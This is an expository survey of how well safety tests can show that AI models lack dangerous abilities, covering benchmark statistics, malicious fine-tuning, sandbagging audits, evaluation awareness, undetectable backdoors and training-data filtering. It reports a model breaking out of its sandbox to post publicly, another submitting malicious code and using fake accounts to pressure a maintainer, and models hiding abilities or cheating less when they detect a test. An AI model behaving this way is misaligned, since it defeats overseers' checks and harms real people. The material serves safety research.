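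There is another reason not to treat the upper bound as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommend using all the available information instead. GPT-2 would get the same bound as a leading model after 3,000 clean trials, but everything else known about GPT-2 suggests a much lower risk. A margin of safety is worth having for the same reason, since failure on easier tasks is information that the count of clean trials leaves out.

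The limits that people would like to set on catastrophic risk are far too low to verify by counting failures. In Buhl and colleagues' sample case, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/*n* rule, showing from experience alone that a system is below that limit would take 30 million disaster-free years of operation. The rest of the confidence has to come from an argument about why the model can't cause such an event.

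*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defends benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or prompts) against critics who consider them nearly worthless. Kaur's calculations of how often a harmful model would pass with a clean record show where benchmarks work.

| Harmful answers per trial | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
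| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. Either is large enough to catch a model that goes wrong once in 100 trials. But a harmful model that goes wrong much less often would probably show no failures on either set.

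### Looking for an ability

Counting prompts that reveal no dangerous ability is an inefficient way to find out whether a model has the ability at all. Kaur calculates that a single campaign by skilled testers can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts, provided that such campaigns usually succeed against models with the ability and usually fail against models without it.

For example, suppose a campaign finds the ability in nine out of ten models that have it, and raises a false alarm for one in ten that don't. If a model has a 50% chance of having the ability, one campaign that finds nothing lowers the probability to 10%, and a second lowers it to about 1%. Kaur estimates that testers would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get evidence as strong as the first campaign's, if they were trying to tell a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000.

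The second campaign has to be run by different people, or at least start from scratch. A hundred prompts from one expert count as one trial if each prompt responds to the model's last answer. Poor scaffolding led GPT-4 Turbo's first testers to miss an ability, and a second team using the same scaffolding would probably have missed it too.

The calculation also requires a success rate, which testers can measure by running the same campaign on a model known to have the ability. Kaur calls this a positive control, and says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate. The rate would show how often the tests miss the ability, which testers can't work out from their ordinary results. But there is no positive control for an ability that no model has yet demonstrated, which is often the case for the most worrying thresholds, so testers have to guess how good their methods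 are.

### When the tests don't resemble real use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the uses that matter. Test prompts are seldom independent, because authors tend to write many variations on a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction. If each template has *m* variants, and the results within a template have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* prompts are worth roughly

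*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 prompts are worth about 880. The upper bound then rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300.

A mismatch with real use is more serious, because a larger test doesn't fix it. The system that gave out bomb-making instructions in Morse code could have passed any number of tests in ordinary English. Kaur points out that a clean test record puts no limit on harm in deployment unless testers can justify an assumption linking the tests to deployment. She compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By her measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Attackers also differ from ordinary users, so this doesn't show that the prompts imitate attackers poorly. Nobody has published a large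 collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with, and Kaur thinks that collecting one should come before making the benchmarks bigger.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is more fundamental than poor sampling. According to the paper, regulators expect AI tests to work like crash tests. But there is no theory of how a neural network will respond to a new input that is comparable to the physics behind crash tests or the biology behind drug trials. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, because a gentler stop involves less force, so one crash provides evidence about many others. Researchers running drug trials likewise use biology to choose their patients, for example by testing doses on people of different weights.

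One example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. In a small imaginary benchmark, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A toy that had learned only to refuse requests containing "help" would get a perfect score, but it would still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asked for "instructions" instead of "help".

This is a good objection to relying on refusals. It also applies to tests of inability, since a model could fail a set of biology tasks for an equally shallow reason, such as an unfamiliar answer format. But extra training on the tasks should remove such obstacles, so the objection is weaker against a well-run inability test than against a refusal benchmark.

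Defenders of testing can also reply that medicine advanced without a complete theory of the body. Kaur recalls that after thalidomide and other failures, regulators demanded larger trials, planned in advance, and allowed drug companies to claim only what the trials could support. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that approved drugs sometimes have side effects that nobody can explain. Statistics can support a prediction without a causal theory if the sample is representative, but malicious users look for the requests the sample left out. Stanovsky and colleagues recommend that a person approve what AI does in high-risk settings. This makes sense for a court or a hospital, but in the pathogen case the danger comes from the person using the AI.

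### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than any of its earlier models had needed. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these are meant to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. The company had not found that Opus 4 crossed the threshold that required them, but it acted because it could not rule this out, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic notes that it released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the less demanding Level 2. In effect, Anthropic had stopped relying on the argument that its best model lacked dangerous abilities and was relying on safeguards instead.

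Nine months later, the company still couldn't say definitely which side of some thresholds its models were on. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models knew enough biology to pass most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory study to try to settle the matter. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

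*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

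The models may still have helped. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial was too small to support a firmer conclusion. Its designers had expected about 19% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

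The trial also measured how much help novices got from the models, which may be much less than the models could provide. Four in ten participants with AI access never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A better-prepared group might have done better with the same models. Hong and colleagues published the results almost six months after the last session, and caution against using them to estimate the worst case. The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests can exaggerate the help a beginner gets, but weak evidence about what a determined group could do with a model released in 2026.

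By then the argument had moved to a higher threshold. Anthropic accepts that its strongest models could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but it still argues that they can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, it called this "a much less clear judgment" for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models. In September, it reported the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

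*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees that the model is probably below the higher threshold but finds the testing thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated task, the reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have scored higher with a larger budget. Anthropic also had not disclosed any independent check of its chemical and biological findings. Adding experts and increasing the budget would cost little compared with training the model, so this part of the uncertainty is fairly easy to reduce.

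### Training a model to do its worst

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on safeguards, because users can remove them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The paper assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

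The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web as it answered specialist questions and looked for deliberate mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the approximate score of human experts. Testing only the released model would have missed this knowledge. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. In cybersecurity, the retraining made little difference, and the model failed every realistic network attack unless it had hints.

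Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. It did slightly better than o3 on one of the company's biology tests and worse on the others. The two were about equal on a set of outside tests. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" even after this training. OpenAI released gpt-oss.

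This was a far more demanding test than counting refusals, the common way of assessing earlier open-weight models, but it still gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could get the model to do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolding simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the material OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They also relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Clymer and colleagues consider that weaker evidence of inability than supervised fine-tuning, because it reinforces successful behaviour without directly encouraging the model to explore intelligently. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI having been right about o3. The margin may have been small, since the company was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" for biology.

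OpenAI's other reason for going ahead was that comparable open-weight models already existed, so gpt-oss would add little to the danger. Wallace and colleagues themselves point out the weakness in this argument. Even if every developer adds only a little to what is already available, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that the model then misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not covered. In one case, it was told to post some results only on the company's internal Slack, but it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle.

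OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", though it calls testing before deployment essential.

Most of what went wrong concerned propensity, because the model did things nobody wanted. But the hour it spent trying to get out of the sandbox is also relevant to ability, since a ten-minute test would have recorded that it couldn't get out. OpenAI could learn from the failure because it was limited and the company could switch the model off. Waiting for a failure and learning from it is a sensible way to find out whether a model tends to post in the wrong place, but a poor way to find out whether it can help someone start an epidemic.

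Outside reviewers distrust safety cases that rest only on a model's inability to cause harm. Google DeepMind had argued that a model could not scheme successfully because it lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the awareness tests were narrow and that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, the reviewers add that observing a black box's behaviour can't by itself give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision.

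*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's case so that it depends mainly on control measures and other safeguards. Tools and memory might still give the model stealth abilities it lacked in testing, but the case would no longer fail as a result. According to the paper, there is good reason to drop the inability argument altogether. A company that publishes its model's weights can't make the same change, because it has no control over what happens to the model after others download it.

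## Could a model hide an ability from tests and inspection?

Researchers have built AI models that sandbag, or hide what they can do, and a team of auditors failed to tell them from harmless ones. There is much less evidence that models sandbag without being trained or told to, and most of it comes from contrived scenarios. But the possibility matters for any inability argument, which treats failure on a test as a sign that the ability is missing.

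Sandbagging also makes repeated testing less useful. In the earlier example, two clean testing campaigns lowered the probability that a model had a dangerous ability from 50% to about 1%. If one in five models with the ability would hide it from every campaign, one clean result lowers the probability only to 24%, and a second lowers it to 20%. The second campaign adds little because a model that hid the ability from the first would also hide it from the second.

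### Who does the hiding

A dishonest developer might train a model to fail biology tests so that a regulator would license it. An attacker with access to the training process could do the same without the developer's knowledge. Neither case requires the model to have goals of its own, and whoever planted the behaviour knows how to switch it off.

A model that sandbagged without the developer's involvement would have to recognise the test, have some reason to do badly, and do so believably. The developer would also be deceived, and can help uncover the sandbagging using its full access to the weights and training records. An outside auditor who suspects the developer also has to question whether those records are reliable.

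Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) add in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident. If a developer tries to remove a model's knowledge of virology but does so only superficially, the model may fail the tests and still have the knowledge. The test result is then as misleading as if someone had intended to deceive.

### Early experiments

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied password-locked models, which researchers train to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a particular string of characters. The researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there, then try to recover it without the password, as an auditor would have to. Training on a few correct examples recovered most of the hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues cite later work with the same result.

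Van der Weij and colleagues showed, also in 2024, that leading models could underperform selectively when told to and imitate the scores of weaker systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a general knowledge test, then asked the models to hit lower targets. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were better at hitting those targets.

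These experiments show that models can sandbag when instructed to, but not that they tend to do so otherwise. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites separate work in which some models underperformed strategically without such an instruction, as part of wider scheming.

### The auditing games

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran the most thorough published test of whether auditors can catch sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tasks. The tasks included hard science questions, programming, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. A model counted as sandbagging if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with its password than without it. The blue team had the weights of all five models but didn't know how the red team had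 trained them.

In a trial game where the red team made little effort to deceive, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three benign models.

The final game was much harder. One sandbagger, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, while another, Oak, did so only on the hacking puzzles. Some of the models had harmless quirks, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 when it could train them. It estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging as follows.

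| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team got one model right out of five. It accused all three benign models and reported that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With training, it got two right, but it still accused two of the three benign models and now missed Oak. (The percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% on a sandbagger to win.)

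Reading the models' answers misled the auditors more than it helped them. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, and the auditors found nothing suspicious in them. An AI tool for analysing transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a possible attempt to stay near 50% and avoid attention. Yew was a copy of the small model that the auditors were using as their trusted reference, with extra layers added that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

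Changing the prompts was no more reliable. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for suspiciously large improvements, but some benign models improved more than Cedar did.

The auditors also used probes, which are simple classifiers that score a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes consistently gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, which arguably made them the best method in the first phase. But they also reacted to harmless quirks of phrasing and didn't work on Oak. The auditors had no good way to check what the probes were detecting, so they gave the results little weight.

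### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

The most successful method was to train a model on a single correct answer to the kind of task it might be sandbagging. This raised Cedar's scores above those it got with its password. The auditors ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking puzzles, but in a later test it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

However, this produced false alarms when used to detect sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions after the same training, and so did the trusted reference model on some reasoning tasks. Nearly every model learned to win at tic-tac-toe, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the moves in the example. The final game had only five models and one blue team, which is too few to calculate a dependable false-alarm rate.

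The false alarms are less of a problem for an inability argument than they first appear. If a model's score on pathogen tasks is still low after training that would have removed any sandbagging, a regulator has the evidence needed to judge that the model can't help with a pathogen, whatever the reason for any increase in the score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tested tasks as a precaution, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging.

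The training has to match the task. Training Cedar on science questions also improved its hacking by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking, so the blue team wrongly became less suspicious. Similarly, training a model on written virology questions might not reveal that it can diagnose a failed experiment. Someone would have to write correct examples of such diagnoses too, and open-ended research may have no agreed correct answers.

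Other methods worked less well than they had in earlier studies. Training the models to stop refusing requests had previously recovered hidden abilities, but it recovered none here. Adding random noise to a model's weights usually lowers its scores, but it can raise a sandbagging model's scores by disrupting whatever makes it underperform. Taylor and colleagues had found that noise roughly doubled the scores of models that were merely told to do badly. For the game's sandbaggers, the best score with noise averaged only 9% above normal on tasks where they were sandbagging, and 4% above normal on tasks where they weren't.

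Password-locked models are also an imperfect stand-in for the real danger. The red team trained the behaviour into them, and it serves no further goal. A model that sandbagged for a reason might be easier to catch, because it might reveal that reason in its written reasoning. It might also be harder to catch, because it might adapt to the auditors' methods, for example by performing well whenever it appeared to be in training and sandbagging elsewhere. The good results from training on one example may not carry over to such a model.

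Work in 2026 has mostly refined detection methods. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrows an idea from neuropsychological tests for faked memory loss. Someone who guesses at 100 questions with four choices each should get about 25 right, and has less than a one in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. Small language models told to underperform did not show this pattern, because they favoured certain positions in the list of answers rather than avoiding the correct ones. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) finds that shuffling the answers can reveal this bias, but advises auditors not to rely on shuffling alone.

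*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) criticises the usual way of evaluating a detector, which is to build one sandbagging model and report how well the detector separates it from an honest one. A detector that passes this test may still fail against someone who knows how it works. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that publishing its explanation of sandbagging could help auditors bring out a withheld ability, but could also help others train models that resist auditors.

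### How often models recognise a test

To deliberately underperform only on tests, a model must be able to tell tests from real use, and models are getting better at this. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) found that evaluation awareness rose steadily with size across 15 models, the largest about 260 times the size of the smallest. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could recognise tests better than chance. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model would correctly tell which was the test about 71% of the time.

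The most capable models recognise tests often enough for developers to report it in their system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic examined internal activity in transcripts from its automated behavioural tests. In 43% of them, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the other test results for it.

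Most of a model's awareness of being tested never appears in what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports clear signs of awareness in 7.6% of turns in test conversations, but the model put it into words in only 1.1%. Someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns that showed awareness.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

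In November, peralice reported stronger effects in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), which tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They fit experiments that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described a year earlier in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), in which removing models' awareness of being tested increased their covert misbehaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

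Models may learn to recognise tests partly from texts about them. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models further on texts that described how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, so they appeared safer. Researchers publish many such descriptions, which end up in the training data of later models unless developers filter them out.

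### Why awareness weakens a clean result

The figures for Fable 5.2 show how much weaker clean test runs are as evidence when a model can recognise a test. If a model cheats in 34% of runs when nothing suggests a test, and behaves the same way during testing, its chance of 20 clean runs in a row is about 1 in 4,000. Twenty clean runs would then be excellent evidence that a model doesn't cheat that often. But if the model recognises the test and cheats in only 7% of runs, the chance rises to 23%. Testers who saw 20 clean runs wouldn't know which calculation to use.

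This problem affected the UK institute's investigation of an incident in July 2026. During a hacking test with live internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better when the investigators tested them, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models had detected that they were being tested.

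Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's October report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, on inadequate grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The investigators advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Testers who follow this advice have to take bad results seriously, even though the model's awareness of the test gives them reason to doubt good ones.

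Nearly all this evidence concerns propensity, and tests of ability differ in two ways. First, a model's awareness that it is being tested casts doubt only on its failures, because it can't produce a correct protocol without the ability to do so. Second, making the test more realistic helps less, because any capable model could recognise a long series of multiple-choice virology questions as an exam. The tester needs the model to try, and training it on the task is a better way to ensure that than disguising the exam.

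### Could an inspector read the weights?

An inspector who has a model's weights can calculate what the model will do with any given prompt, but checking every possible prompt is far harder because there are so many. The inspector would therefore like to find a hidden ability by examining the weights directly.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find.

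To make this precise, let *D* be any inspection procedure that runs in a reasonable time and outputs 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such *D*,

| Pr[*D*(honest model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1] | ≤ negl(*λ*).

Here *λ* is the security level, roughly the length of the secret key, and negl(*λ*) shrinks extremely fast as *λ* grows. In other words, every inspection procedure flags backdoored models at almost exactly the same rate as models without backdoors.

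The result has two versions, depending on what the inspector can see. If the inspector can only send inputs to the model, a trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any model. The method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, the inspector would in effect have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

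The version for an inspector who has the weights, architecture and training data is more surprising but narrower. It covers certain methods that train a simple classifier on randomly chosen features. Even a trainer who must use a prescribed algorithm and prescribed data can plant a backdoor if he secretly controls the random numbers the algorithm uses. The inspector then cannot distinguish the backdoored model from one trained with properly generated random numbers.

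This result matters to anyone who buys a model from a trainer they don't trust, and the paper calls it a decisive negative result for current forms of accountability. It means that a regulator who inspects the weights and finds nothing wrong can't, in general, conclude that a dishonest developer has hidden nothing. Checking the training process might help. If someone else supplied the random numbers and could repeat the run, the developer would lose the control that the second version requires. But repeating a leading developer's training run would be enormously expensive.

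### Why ordinary training is different

The theorem shows that someone can deliberately plant an undetectable backdoor under the stated conditions, but not that backdoors appear by themselves. The proof depends on a secret key that the trainer has and the inspector lacks, and an honest developer has no such key and doesn't tamper with the random numbers. The version of the theorem in which the inspector has access to the weights also doesn't cover the ordinary training of a large language model.

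By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a model can learn a backdoor's trigger from examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too. The proof assumes that the attacker adds labelled examples to the training data, some with the trigger and some without, and that the secret rule for recognising the trigger affects nothing else in the training. The defender can then learn the rule by running the same training procedure, with the same error rate. If 1,000 examples teach the model to recognise the trigger 98% of the time, another 1,000 should let the defender recognise it as reliably. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either.

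Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters are consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

What a model picks up by itself in ordinary training also comes from examples, which suggests that an accidental hidden rule should be learnable in the same way. But the defender in Kaneko's proof already has examples of the trigger, and finding those may be the hardest part. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing a rule differs from discovering that a model has one. The proof does not help an inspector who has no idea what might trigger a hidden ability.

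### What inspection has found so far

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, can already detect some things a model doesn't say. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used probes on the internals of a 70-billion-parameter model to detect whether a prompt looked like a test or real use. Anthropic's internal analyses of Mythos 5 indicated that the model recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

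Researchers can change this internal activity as well as read it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which adjusting a model's representation of being tested changed how readily it complied with harmful requests. Testers could repeat a test with that representation weakened and compare the results, which would give them roughly the information cheema wanted from Anthropic.

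These tools are much better at finding a hidden ability than at ruling one out. They examine the activity that a particular prompt produces, so they may miss an ability that the prompt doesn't call on. They also raise false alarms. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into simpler features that people can try to label. They found features related to hedging and programming errors in the two sandbaggers. But in the ordinary model that both were made from, the most active feature during the tests was associated with refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

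No published tool can search a leading model's weights and establish that they contain no knowledge of how to make a pathogen. For now, an auditor with access to the weights will probably learn more by training the model on that task than by inspecting the weights. Training works best as a test when the developer is honest and hasn't built in a backdoor designed to survive it.

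## Can a model be built without a dangerous ability, and can that be checked?

An auditor who trains a model on pathogen tasks is looking for virology that the model learned earlier. Developers can try to prevent the model from learning any, most simply by leaving virology out of the training data. In experiments on small models, this reduces general ability only slightly, and a user who can only send prompts gets very little virology from the filtered model. Someone who has the weights is harder to stop, because they can teach the model what it missed, which by one estimate costs less than $100. An outsider also cannot tell from the weights alone whether the developer left virology out.

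### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models were trained on the full collection of documents and others on a filtered one. To build the filter, the researchers used another AI model to list the key terms in 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. The strict version removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict version, for the last phase, used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

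O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions that stand in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous themselves. A model that always chose the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, which scored each answer separately instead of showing the model all four, the filtered models did no better than chance. These models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

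Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made their models easier to manipulate with certain prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude without any precise information, whereas the details of a laboratory method come from a small number of documents. If so, filtering can limit what a model knows about pathogens but won't make it less likely to help with harmful requests.

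Several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data by August 2025. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by training them further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers can add after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly broke the added safeguards but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

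Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford press release that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious and concedes that the attack's 10,000 training steps are not very many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack takes about ten hours on a high-end chip, or $50, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100.

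Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text could be the real obstacle, since the documents and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The protection may therefore depend more on the scarcity of the text than on the model itself, and the text would not be scarce for a government with its own weapons scientists.

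Maiwald and colleagues experimented on protein language models, which learn from proteins' amino acid sequences instead of from sentences. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and someone could misuse them to help design a new pathogen. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them but hardly affected predictions for other proteins, and the gap grew with model size. Restoring the lost performance also cost more for larger models, but only $47 to $79 for the largest.

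In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make a removed ability harder to restore, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models on filtered text, but after every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical text they had removed, making the model worse at predicting it. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a large improvement, about twentyfold, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% as much text as the model was first trained on, or the length of fifteen to twenty books.

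### What a model can work out or look up

Bostrom worried that a system given information only about peptide chemistry might infer a good deal about other subjects. The protein experiments give a rough measure of how far such inference goes. Models trained without any proteins labelled as viral still got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as model size increased, presumably because viruses obey the same chemistry as everything else. Their improvement with size was about 36% of that of models trained on unfiltered data.

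That average combines very different results for different viruses. Filtering made the largest model's predictions much worse for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but almost no worse for the influenza family. An inspector who saw only the average would have wrongly concluded that filtering had substantially limited the model's ability to make predictions about influenza.

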